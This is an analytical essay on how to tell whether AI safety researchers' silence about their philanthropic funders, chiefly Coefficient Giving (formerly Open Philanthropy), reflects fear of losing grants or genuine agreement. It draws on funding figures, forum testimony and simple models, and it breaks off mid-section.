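# How to tell funder-induced silence from genuine agreement in AI safety

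## Who pays for AI safety research, and why silence is hard to interpret

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Some researchers test models for dangerous abilities or look for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Others write policy proposals, and many train newcomers. AI companies, governments and philanthropists pay them, with philanthropists funding much of the work done by nonprofits and independent researchers.

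Philanthropic money for AI safety research comes from a small number of funders, and the people who depend on it rarely criticise those funders in public. They may be afraid of losing the money, or they may have little to complain about because they think the funders are broadly right. These two explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside.

### The funders

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away across all its causes (Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026).

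Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks how much funders give. Manifund, itself a small funder, is a platform where people post projects for donors to back. It warns that many of its numbers are best guesses from public information. These are its figures for six funders as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (projected) | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Published grant lists; a staff member's forecast |
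| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A staff member's post; a target on a hiring page that Longview later took down |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Its own published recommendations |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | A forum page; an upper limit covering all its focus areas |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | A public grants database; an estimate for the successor fund |
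| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | An estimate, with no list of grants yet public |

The $409 million may include money for dangers other than AI, because Manifund added up two grant lists, $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's AI fund and $85.0 million from its fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risks. It may also be missing some AI grants, since Coefficient Giving does not publish every grant. In a September 2026 post, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its head of grantmaking on these risks put spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding alone at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Spending was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. As recently as March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had said that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year.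 By May, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures and more from other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises.

Among the other funders, Longview mostly advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which part-time recommenders assess applications on a donor's behalf. In 2025 the only donor was Jaan Tallinn, and SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the money expected from that round at $34.92 million. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on the misuse of AI, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of AIs.

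The Long-Term Future Fund was far smaller than these, but an individual with an unproven project could apply to it at any time without an introduction. Its managers closed it in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), by one of those managers, gives several reasons, including the legal and reputational risk that the fund's more unusual grants created for its host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Transformative AI Fund now does similar work with a seed grant of about $0.9 million.

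The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is a newcomer to funding AI safety research. OpenAI has announced that the foundation will pay for independent testing of models and for foundational safety research, with the work led by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company. In June 2026 the foundation reported that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. By November it had named no recipients, so outsiders cannot yet check how much of the $250 million is safety research in the usual sense.

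The thirteen rows of Manifund's table add up to roughly $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 per cent. The projections for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54 per cent. Both percentages are rough because money that passes through two funders is counted twice.

They also make the funders look more separate than they are, so a researcher who counts the alternatives to Coefficient Giving may count the same fortune twice. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to SFF's main round in 2026 and supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the recommenders allotted. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun making grants to individuals, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and took over its career-transition programme in September 2026. Some years earlier, the chair of the Long-Term Future Fund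 also worked for Open Philanthropy, an overlap that the two organisations set out to end, according to *EA Funds organisational update*.

How much this matters to a given person depends on where their organisation gets its budget. Redwood Research, a technical lab, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and the funder's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two further years. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that infrastructure of this kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, has a broader mix of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's backers. Diversifying is hard, though. When a commenter asked why good organisations still had funding gaps, Muehlhauser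 replied that some were trying to diversify, and that "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". A *funded role* is a job, fellowship or grant that depends on a funder's continued goodwill, and much of the nonprofit side of the field consists of such roles.

Jobs at AI companies raise a different problem. A safety researcher at OpenAI who keeps quiet about the company is its employee, and often has a duty of confidentiality and owns shares in it. A foundation's grantee has no such ties to the foundation, only the hope of another grant. Foundations and AI companies do compete for the same people, and according to Coefficient Giving, some of those it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a company.

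Some funding is hard to classify as either industry or independent money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, runs a fund for outside researchers, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million in grants to eleven of them. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success. If Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, their staff may become major donors, and many expect Coefficient Giving to handle a good part of that money. Berger responded to the suspicion this invites by saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." For grantees of such funders, criticism of an AI company could become a *funder-sensitive topic*, meaning one on which public statements could plausibly embarrass or displease a particular funder.

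### Five reasons for saying nothing

*Chilling* means that people keep a view to themselves because they expect to lose funding if they voice it. This can happen without any threat, and even when the expectation is wrong. *Genuine agreement* means that people voice no dissent because they have none.

Ines is an invented researcher whose nonprofit gets most of its budget from Coefficient Giving. The funder has decided to put more effort into creating organisations from scratch. This strategy is real, and Muehlhauser describes staff who identify a gap in the field, headhunt a founder to fill it and help the new project start. Ines writes publicly about AI most weeks but has written nothing about this strategy.

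Perhaps Ines thinks the plan is a mistake because she expects small established groups to be underfunded while grantmakers try to attract founders. She has drafted a post arguing this but won't publish it while her grant renewal is pending. Her speech is chilled even if the grantmaker handling the renewal would have enjoyed the draft and shared it with colleagues.

Or she has thought the plan over and finds it sensible. Then there is no draft, and her silence is genuine agreement.

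*Self-selection* explains why so many of her colleagues would agree too. Ines entered the field because she found certain arguments about AI risk convincing, and the same arguments had convinced the funder's staff some years earlier. People who thought the arguments were silly chose other work, so nobody in AI safety will hear any opinions they have on how Coefficient Giving should find its founders.

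With *funder selection*, the grantmaker does the sorting by choosing whom to fund. Ines and someone who saw the problem differently both applied for money, and the grantmaker picked Ines. Nobody changed or hid a view. The other applicant may still be objecting publicly, but without a grant and perhaps without a job in the field.

Funders have plenty of room to select in this way. Manifund describes Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic as finding most of their grants through their own research, with open applications playing a smaller part. Even unprompted proposals, according to Muehlhauser, often get "some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". He believes that SFF, by contrast, makes nearly all its grants in response to applications. This doesn't prove that grantmakers prefer people who share their outlook, since a funder could recruit a founder precisely for being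 contrary. But in his letter, the chief executive warns colleagues against a "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors.

Self-selection and funder selection both leave a field of people who genuinely agree. But even if no one in the field is afraid to disagree, selection may have kept out most of the critics, in which case the consensus is weaker evidence than the number of people who share it would suggest.

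The last possibility is ordinary politeness. Ines disagrees with the strategy, but she knows the people who devised it, thinks public complaint is rude, and has already told one of them privately. Her silence has nothing to do with money, so guaranteeing her salary for ten years wouldn't change it, whereas chilling would end with that guarantee and she would post her draft. The guarantee also wouldn't change her silence if she were simply too busy to comment. Real people will often have a mixture of these motives and may not know how much each one matters.

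### What a count of critics leaves open

Suppose a share *d* of researchers disagrees with a funder on some point, and a share *s* of those dissenters keeps quiet about it. The share that dissents in public is then

*d*(1 − *s*).

Say that ten researchers in every hundred criticise the funder openly. If *d* is 10 per cent and *s* is zero, those ten are all the critics there are. But if *d* is 40 per cent and *s* is 75 per cent, forty people disagree, thirty of them say nothing, and the public count is again ten. Plenty of other pairs fit as well. Writing *p* for the share who dissent in public, *s* = 1 − *p*/*d*, so with *p* at 10 per cent the silent share can lie anywhere from zero up to 90 per cent, which is the case where everybody disagrees. (The formula assumes that people who criticise in public mean it. Anyone who poses as a critic pushes *p* up.)

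Tracking public dissent over time does not help much, because a rise can reflect a change in opinion or in willingness to speak. If public dissent rises from 10 to 15 per cent of the field, disagreement may have spread from 40 to 60 per cent while three quarters of dissenters stayed quiet, as before. Or disagreement may have stayed at 40 per cent while the share of dissenters who keep quiet fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent.

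Some people criticise Coefficient Giving publicly. Under Muehlhauser's post of May 2026, a commenter who had sometimes served as a temporary grantmaker for SFF asked how a funder could be short of staff but not of places to put money, when he could name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million each. Muehlhauser gave several reasons, including the funder's bar for returns and a queue of grants waiting for investigation. Another commenter called the organisation's old grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". This thread shows that *s* is below 100 per cent, but not how far below, because readers who agreed with the critics and didn't comment can't be counted. It may also matter that the first critic had helped distribute another donor's money, which is a more comfortable position than waiting for a grant renewal.

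Selection lowers *d*, no matter who does the selecting. Chilling and politeness both raise *s*, so even a good estimate of *s* would not show how much of the silence comes from fear and how much from politeness.

Both accounts can be partly true at once. In the example with forty dissenters, sixty of the hundred researchers have no disagreement to voice, and thirty disagree but stay silent. Estimating *s*, the share of dissenters who stay silent, is therefore more useful than asking which account is correct. A single average for the whole field, however, could hide large differences between groups. Suppose that thirty of the forty dissenters are in funded roles and ten have some other income. If twenty-seven of the thirty and three of the ten stay silent, *s* is still 75 per cent and ten people still speak. But the funder does not pay seven of those ten, and nearly all the dissent among grantees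 remains unspoken.

Willingness to speak also varies by topic. Ines might argue freely about research methods but go silent on a decision the donors made, such as Good Ventures' exits from several causes in 2024 or its reopening in 2025. So *s* has to be estimated for particular people on particular subjects, which requires a different kind of evidence from a count of critics. One source would be a setting where people can speak candidly without risk, which would give an estimate of *d*. Another would be a group whose dependence on the money changed while their opinions had no particular reason to. Either might yield a *signature*, an observable pattern that is more probable under one account than under the other. The ratio of the two probabilities (the likelihood ratio) measures how strong that evidence is.

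## The case that funders chill dissent

Oliver Habryka has made the case at greatest length. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish and argue. Open Philanthropy used to fund Lightcone's wider work, and Habryka counts Lightcone among the organisations that lost access to its money when Good Ventures stopped funding several causes in 2024. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) announced the change on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. The dropped causes made up less than 5 per cent of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking, and the announcement did not list them all.

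Habryka gave his view in a long LessWrong comment on a short post by Michael Dickens, who wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy to do a good job on AI safety. The comment must date from between June and early November 2024, because Habryka calls the exits recent and a reply refers to that year's US presidential election as upcoming.

Habryka argued that an organisation working on long-term risks could keep its Open Philanthropy money only if it looked safe for the funder's public relations. That meant its people could not say weird or controversial things, annoy the funder's potential allies or look likely to become the funder's political opponents. He thought Open Philanthropy would never ask for this directly, because the request would be embarrassing if it got out, and that grantees who missed the hint would "just get less and less funding", or lose all of it.

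He warned readers that he was "speculating about adversarial and somewhat deceptive PR optimization". He was quite confident about the broad trends but thought he was more likely to be wrong here than on subjects where people have less reason to disguise what they do. But he also said that several Open Philanthropy staff members had confirmed to him that an organisation working in one of the dropped areas could lose funding for everything else it did, with occasional exceptions where that work was a small fraction of the whole. He did not name the staff members. When someone asked for examples of right-of-centre projects that had been refused, he knew of no public ones and was uncomfortable disclosing what organisations had told him privately. The lack of public examples could mean that grantees are afraid to speak, or that the funder rarely refuses anyone on such grounds.

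Habryka's description also covers two different processes. A grantee who takes the hint and abandons a critical draft has been chilled. Under funder selection, people who don't take hints lose their funding, and the grantees who remain may never have had any criticism to withhold. Habryka writes repeatedly about "the kind of person" who can get a grant, which fits selection at least as well as fear.

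In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, an April 2025 podcast interview with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, Habryka explained where he thought the constraints came from. He said Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He also said Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be *obviously* low-risk to get through. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided" and said Habryka was unhappy about this too. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

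Berger's announcement lends some support to the part about contact, since he said that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited bandwidth. Moskovitz disputed the part about reputation. In 2024 he called "PR risk" too narrow a frame and said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were also limited. A commenter collected these objections under the LessWrong version of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, and Habryka replied that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad strokes while objecting to particular misreadings. The distinction may not matter much to a grantee deciding whether to publish something, because a post that takes up a week of the donor's time in arguments is unwelcome even if it doesn't harm his reputation.

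### What other people report

Another commenter in the LessWrong thread was less bothered than Habryka by "playing politics" and thought some tact and networking was probably good for people in AI safety. They still described "explicit/implicit cultural pressure" on people around Open Philanthropy to "stay in line", and a strong emphasis on "checking-in" with others before saying or doing things. They also claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk to policymakers. They said the funder would probably answer that the messengers were too inexperienced and the possible harm too great. They thought the blocking had become less severe over time.

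This testimony is useful because it comes from someone who disagrees with Habryka about a good deal and claims to have watched some of these events, but not all of it points to chilling. The same commenter complained of an "intellectual monoculture" that would not have fostered the thinking behind some of the best-known public warnings about AI. People in a monoculture may be silent because the dissenting thought never occurs to them. Checking in is ambiguous as well. If Ines, the invented grantee with an unpublished draft, drops it after showing it to a colleague, she may have been persuaded that it is wrong, which is genuine agreement, or only that it is unwise, which is chilled speech.

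Some of the complaints concern Anthropic. Dickens pointed out that Moskovitz had money invested in the company and that senior people at the funder and the company were friends. In another discussion, a commenter had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign publicly for AI safety policies, because of fears about the effect on Anthropic. This is hearsay, and the comment doesn't make clear whether the funder or the campaigners were afraid. Campaigners are chilled if they tone down their own statements to protect their grants, but a funder that declines to pay for a campaign has made a choice about strategy. Another participant asked for specific experiences, which would help to distinguish the two cases.

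In the discussion below Berger's announcement, Moskovitz conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", deferring to Habryka's reading of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt. He said he had not been aiming for this and would try to mitigate it. He has since deleted his account, so his comments appear without a name, but one of them describes the funding decisions as the writer's own. A donor has little reason to invent such an admission, which makes it more persuasive than the same claim from a critic. But he was accepting Habryka's impression, which concerned the funder's employees rather than its grantees. The employees' caution could spread to grantees, who learn what the donor wants mainly from them.

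### How people could fall silent without a threat

These accounts suggest a chain of events that involves no threats. One funder supplies most of the money and gives few reasons for its refusals. People guess at the reasons, and senior colleagues pass on the guesses as advice. Someone like Ines then hears this advice and puts her draft away.

Open Philanthropy's dominance is the best-documented part of this case, and Habryka describes how the field could depend on it more than its share of the funding suggests. METR, which tests AI models, and the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making them safe, mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. Habryka wrote in 2024 that they therefore took up a large part of what other donors gave, which left less for everyone else. A reply in the same thread objected that Open Philanthropy was not a very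 big funder of technical research. Habryka agreed that its funding for technical research had been limited, at roughly $50 million a year, but said it also paid for a great deal of policy work and training.

Researchers have other options. A reader commenting on an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, said that AI companies, government institutes, startups and universities now do safety research. Another advised anyone wanting to stay independent to combine several sources of income, including paid work unrelated to their research, but admitted that this takes time and effort. These options are more useful to an individual who can move than to the director of a nonprofit with twenty salaries to pay.

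A comment by Moskovitz, quoted under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, is evidence that the funder withholds its reasons. He declined to detail specific decisions because "additional information is used as additional attack surface area", and said he would "choose to be less legible instead". He was explaining why he wouldn't say more in public, and a rejected applicant may well hear more in private. Berger said that Open Philanthropy had already notified the grantees affected by the 2024 exits, and he apologised to them for the surprise. But researchers who only watched from outside had to work out what the decisions meant for them.

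Readers of Berger's post immediately started guessing which causes Good Ventures was leaving. Some supplied partial lists from what they had heard, and someone asked for the source. One person concluded that the donors were cutting animal welfare to pay for AI, then retracted the complaint after another commenter explained that the budget for farm animals was unchanged. That mistake was easy to correct because the person had posted it publicly. If a researcher privately concludes that an opinion is dangerous to express, nobody has the chance to correct her.

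Even well-connected people can misjudge what a funder will support. In 2024, Habryka's best guess was that Redwood Research could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, although he said he was quite uncertain. The funder made its large grant to Redwood in November 2025. The funder's attitude may have changed by then, so the grant does not prove that Habryka was wrong in 2024. But anyone who still believed at the end of 2025 that the funder would not support Redwood was mistaken.

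Less evidence exists on whether senior colleagues pass on caution about *speech*. Habryka said that he met implicit and explicit discouragement when he worked on new ways to distribute other donors' money, and that he "mostly picked up" on it in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and others. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear the organisation might have dissuaded him. Another participant regretted advising people against taking well-paid jobs in order to donate, and suspected that the advice had too much influence because they were unusually vocal online. So informal advice does seem to affect which projects and careers people choose. The evidence on speech itself includes the commenter's account of checking in, and reports from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two critics of the field, of private warnings that criticism could cost people funding.

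### Whether a mistaken belief is enough

The last step depends on what Ines believes. Let *B* be the value she places on publishing her criticism, *L* the loss if the funder ends her grant, *p* the extra risk of losing the grant that she thinks publication would bring, and *r* the chance she gives herself of replacing the money elsewhere. If money were her only worry, she would publish when

*B* > *p*(1 − *r*)*L*.

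Suppose publishing is worth $2,000 to a researcher, losing her grant would cost her $80,000, and she has an even chance of finding another funder. She will publish only if she thinks doing so adds less than 5 percentage points to her risk of losing the grant. With no other funder available, the threshold falls to 2.5 points. A concentrated funding market can therefore silence people who think retaliation is unlikely.

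The formula doesn't include the funder's real behaviour. If the true risk is 1 per cent but Ines believes it is 10 per cent, she stays silent, though she would have published had she known the true risk. A funder can therefore chill dissent without intending to punish anyone. The mistaken belief can also last, because a researcher who doesn't publish won't find out that she would have kept her grant.

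The funder can try to correct such beliefs. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser said he was seeing more and more misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's team on catastrophic risks funded and why. He added that the team thought it normal for grantees to disagree with it, even substantially. This lowers *p* for Ines only if she believes him and thinks his assurance covers the donors as well as the staff. One reader asked whether to infer anything from his not mentioning Good Ventures.

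Seeing a colleague criticise the funder and then get another grant would probably reassure a grantee, but it is unclear how often she would see this. *Criticism Thread*, a post inviting complaints about Open Philanthropy, said that the effective altruism forum seemed to contain few specific criticisms of the funder, although Moskovitz had described the forum as a kind of appeals board for the funder's conflicts of interest. On the other hand, Berger's 2024 announcement drew 143 comments, some of them very critical. Habryka wrote several of the harshest, but a grantee could discount his example because his organisation had already lost most of what it stood to lose. She would learn most from the experience of people who criticised the funder while a renewal was pending.

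The claim that funders chill dissent would be hard to test if its proponents could attribute any silence to an unrecorded hint. They can avoid this by predicting patterns that others can check. If chilling is common, researchers should criticise a funder more freely once they stop depending on its money, even when their opinions haven't changed. Funded researchers should voice less criticism than comparable colleagues with other income. They should be quietest on funder-sensitive topics, some of which Habryka has ranked by risk, and speak more freely on equally difficult topics that don't concern the funder. People should also criticise funders more when they speak anonymously or in confidence than when they use their own names, and this gap should be widest among those with a grant to lose.

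## The case that the agreement is genuine

Luke Muehlhauser, who posts on the effective altruism forum as lukeprog, disputes that Open Philanthropy funded only people who agreed with it. His team there recommended grants on AI governance and policy, so he knew more than outsiders did about who had received money and why, though he also had a stake in the funder's reputation. On 14 November 2024 he wrote that it had funded "hundreds of people who disagree with us in a major way" about the premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI poses risks on that scale at all. He said grantees also disagreed with one another very often and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies.

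He described a funder with reasons to behave like this. His colleagues were unsure how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were most worrying and what would reduce them. Most of their AI funding had therefore gone to developing talent and to basic research, with less for campaigns for particular measures. A funder in that position can benefit from paying people who think it is wrong. For example, a sceptic's honest forecast of AI progress is useful to the funder, while a forecast written to please it is close to worthless.

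Muehlhauser also said that most of the guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy refused a grant were wrong. It turned down the vast majority of what it saw, very often because another organisation was better placed to fund the work or because the team had other priorities that quarter. So a critic's application may well fail for reasons unrelated to the criticism. A refused project could also get money elsewhere, since staff recommended projects to other donors. Those donors declined most of the recommendations, but in the previous year his colleagues had helped direct tens of millions of dollars of their money, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently dropped.

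On 3 December Muehlhauser responded to a different suspicion, that people in effective altruism play down the danger of AI to sound respectable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), everyone dies. He thought many people in effective altruism chose milder wording because of what one can say "in polite company". Muehlhauser replied that since 2010 he had read the arguments as implying that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He attributed his remaining difference with Yudkowsky mainly to "differing epistemic practices", meaning different views on how confident anyone can reasonably be about poorly understood technologies. He became more agnostic once he allowed for other people's opinions and comparable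 cases.

If Muehlhauser is right, a researcher who sounds milder than Yudkowsky may simply have milder beliefs. But Muehlhauser was describing his own speech, and he worked for the funder, so he had no grant to lose. He also partly defers to other people who have thought about the topic. If a hundred researchers do this, they can agree sincerely and still provide much less evidence than a hundred who reached the same conclusion independently.

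### The argument from funded dissenters

These observations can form part of a general argument about silence:

1. Some people in the field openly disagree with the funder.
2. The funder pays many of them.
3. They do not lose money or work because they disagree.
4. Other researchers could therefore disagree at little cost, so those who say nothing mostly have no disagreement to voice.

Muehlhauser was correcting misconceptions about grants, and the fourth step goes further than anything he wrote.

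The first premise is hard to deny, because when two grantees advocate opposite policies, at least one of them must disagree with the funder, whatever the funder's view is. Individual dissenters are also easy to find. Matthew Barnett, who is sceptical of several standard arguments about AI risk, wrote in lukeprog's thread on 4 December 2024 that he could accept noticeably more risk in exchange for faster AI progress. He also didn't think AI governance should aim to keep humans in control. In his experience, people hadn't maligned or censored him much, but they had largely ignored his arguments.

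Barnett was answering titotal, a commenter who had described "massive social pressure" in effective altruism to take seriously the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Titotal suspected that some people call the risk worrying out of politeness but secretly think it is nonsense. Linch, another participant, pointed out that Barnett's estimates of the risk were fairly close to the median, so his experience may not apply to people who consider the danger negligible. Barnett replied that his differences in values and underlying beliefs should count at least as much as his final estimate.

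A researcher whose criticism is ignored may stop arguing without being afraid or having changed her mind. A commenter on Ozzie Gooen's *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, a forum post from the months after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, described how some critical posts on deceptive alignment, the idea that an AI might pretend to share its developers' goals, had been received. The commenter knew the writer of those posts to be well qualified, but said each post got at best one or two replies that engaged with its substance.

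The second premise rests mostly on Muehlhauser's word. He linked to an example but didn't give the total number of grantees, so readers can't tell from his account what share the "hundreds" made up. It would also help to know when they disagreed, because someone whose scepticism was public before she applied knows that the funder accepted it, while someone who changes her mind halfway through a grant has no such reassurance.

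A forum reply to Cremer and Kemp, the two critics who reported private warnings about funding, made a similar argument about an institution, saying that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, had kept receiving grants while critics worked there. This is evidence that funders don't punish a whole institute for what a few of its members write, but it is weaker evidence about how those members would fare if they applied for grants themselves. The institute might also have kept its grants because its critics held back to protect their colleagues' salaries.

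### Whether critics pay a price

*Doing EA Better*, a long pseudonymous critique of effective altruism, claimed that many people agreed with much of it but stayed quiet because they could lose their careers and funding if they spoke up. One reader asked which major critics, other than Cremer and Kemp, had suffered serious personal consequences. The reader reported being rewarded for arguing that effective altruists had spent most of their money badly, and mentioned a very young writer who had done well by criticising the movement's views on economic growth.

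The reply was that there are few examples because fear stops critiques from appearing. Its other point was that people would more easily accept criticism from the reader, who had been a well-known researcher at a central organisation. The claim about fear is as hard to test as an unrecorded hint from a funder. Still, the people who have spoken are not a representative sample of everyone who wanted to.

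Suppose a hundred researchers want to criticise a funder. Sixty of them face a 1 per cent chance of losing a grant over it, and forty face a 10 per cent chance. Everyone judges their own risk correctly, and only the sixty decide to speak. There is a better than even chance that all sixty keep their funding, in which case an observer would conclude that criticism is safe. If all hundred had spoken, between four and five would have lost a grant on average. The observer's conclusion reflects survivorship bias, because the forty at higher risk never enter the sample.

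Gooen thought the people who could offer the best critiques generally stayed quiet, while the loud critics had less to lose and often knew less. A commenter said this could mislead a funder. People who mostly agree with the funder feel safe enough to push back, so it concludes that everyone feels free to speak, while people with more important disagreements say nothing. The hundreds of dissenters Muehlhauser described are harder to dismiss as people who mostly agree, because he said they disagreed about fundamental premises.

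An outsider would also struggle to tell whether a funder had punished a critic. According to Gooen, funders very rarely say anything bad about an organisation in public, and their main signal of disapproval is a refusal to fund it. Muehlhauser warned that outsiders can't infer the cause of a refusal from the refusal itself. This is as good a reason to doubt a critic who blames a failed application on her criticism as it is to doubt anyone who claims that no application has ever failed for this reason.

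### Disagreeing about AI and criticising the donor

Habryka agreed with Muehlhauser that Open Philanthropy seemed happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. But replying in Muehlhauser's thread on the day of the original post, he said his "honest best guess" was that this was much less true of Good Ventures. He thought public criticism of the foundation or of Moskovitz could affect whether Open Philanthropy could get a grant through, and that criticising Open Philanthropy itself might also do some harm, though much less. He gave no example of a grant lost for this reason. Muehlhauser answered several of Habryka's other points five days later but not this one. He had said at the start that he would have little time for comments, so his silence is weak evidence either way.

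Nearly all the dissent Muehlhauser described is disagreement with the theory behind a grant, such as a grantee's view that AI is harmless. A donor could welcome that and still resent a grantee who says Moskovitz dropped causes for bad reasons, because she is criticising the person whose money pays her. Muehlhauser later listed staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies, but that isn't criticism of the funder either.

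In August 2022 Claire Zabel, who worked at Open Philanthropy, shared the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* on the forum. Part of it discussed a critique of Open Philanthropy's work on criminal justice. Alexander wrote that he couldn't have guessed the conclusion of this specific critique, but could predict the conclusion of sweeping criticism pretty well. A specific critique is a better test of a funder's tolerance because it can show that identifiable people made a bad decision. Zabel's willingness to share the essay suggests that staff were relaxed about such criticism, though she was writing in a personal capacity and had played no part in the programme.

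The thread also allows a check on one outside guess, that Good Ventures avoided policy work that was "even slightly right of center". Muehlhauser's original post said his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to several funders. When a reader noticed that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures, he confirmed that the foundation did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said the boundaries were fuzzy and far from what the rumour claimed. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, but there were too few promising projects. Habryka did not believe this and thought Muehlhauser's team was out of touch with most of the people who could do the work. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy Good Ventures avoided, but got no answer in the thread.

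So the rumour exaggerated a real preference. A donor who declines to fund some political work is practising funder selection, which need not frighten existing grantees. But grantees who later learn about such a preference from a comment thread may wonder what other preferences nobody has mentioned.

### From the funder's tolerance to researchers' silence

The fourth step requires researchers to know how tolerant the funder is, because a mistaken fear is enough to keep people quiet. Muehlhauser's point about wrong guesses counts against the argument, since outsiders who usually misjudge why grants fail may also overestimate how often criticism is the reason.

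A defender of the argument can answer that the existence of hundreds of funded dissenters would reassure someone like Ines, the invented grantee with the unpublished draft. This is plausible if she knows some of them and their disagreements resemble her own, but less so if the dissenters she knows of doubt AI risk while her draft attacks the funder's strategy.

Gooen had done some funding work himself, knew many of the funders and respected most of them, but wrote that "they still make me very nervous". He blamed the situation more than the people, because there were few funders and their opinions seemed closely correlated. A critic who writes the blog *Ineffective Altruism* described a happier experience in a comment on Gooen's post. Though frightened at times, the critic was regularly invited to speak at the movement's events and found its members more open to criticism than many other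 communities. But the comment is about how readers and event organisers treat a critic, and a grantee waiting for a renewal has more specific worries.

The funded dissenters are good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not require its grantees to share its beliefs about AI. If most of the silence about funders comes from genuine agreement, people who leave funded roles should criticise their former funders about as much as they did before, unless their opinions have changed. Funded researchers may be less critical than unfunded ones because of selection, but researchers with the same opinions should speak equally freely with or without a grant. Researchers should be no quieter about a funder's own decisions than about equally difficult subjects on which they have as much to object to. When asked anonymously or confidentially, people should express little disagreement with funders that they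 have not already expressed under their own names, and grantees should reveal no more of it than everyone else.

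## What each account predicts, and how much an observation can show

The two accounts of why researchers rarely criticise their funders predict different things about four patterns. Each pattern can also have innocent causes that could be mistaken for funder-induced silence.

| Signature | If chilling is common | If the agreement is genuine | What could mimic chilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franker speech after funding ends | People criticise a former funder more once they stop needing its money, though their opinions haven't changed | They criticise it about as much as before, unless their opinions change | Leavers have more free time, pick up a new employer's outlook or resent losing the money |
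| Gap between funded and unfunded positions | Funded people voice less criticism than unfunded people with the same opinions | Funded people voice less criticism only if they disagree less | Self-selection and funder selection leave grantees with fewer disagreements |
| Silence on funder-sensitive topics | Grantees go quiet about the funder's decisions but argue freely about equally difficult subjects | Grantees are no quieter about the funder's decisions, if they object to them as much | Outsiders know too little about grant decisions to criticise them well |
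| Private–public gap | People criticise funders more in confidence, above all when they have a grant to lose | People say much the same in both settings, with or without a grant | People are politer under their own names, and anonymous surveys attract the aggrieved |

The gap between funded and unfunded researchers is the easiest of these to misread. If grantees criticise Coefficient Giving half as often as university academics do, that shows little until we know whether they also disagree with it half as often.

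Politeness can make people franker in private than in public, whoever pays their salary. In the discussion of *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, a commenter called criticism "genuinely very difficult to do without annoying people", even for someone trying not to. A wider private–public gap among grantees than among other people would therefore be better evidence of funder-induced silence than the gap alone. It would still be imperfect evidence, because grantees are also more likely to know the funder's staff personally and may hold back out of politeness.

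### How much one observation shows

An observation supports chilling only if it is more probable under chilling than under genuine agreement. The likelihood ratio says by how much, and it changes the odds by simple multiplication:

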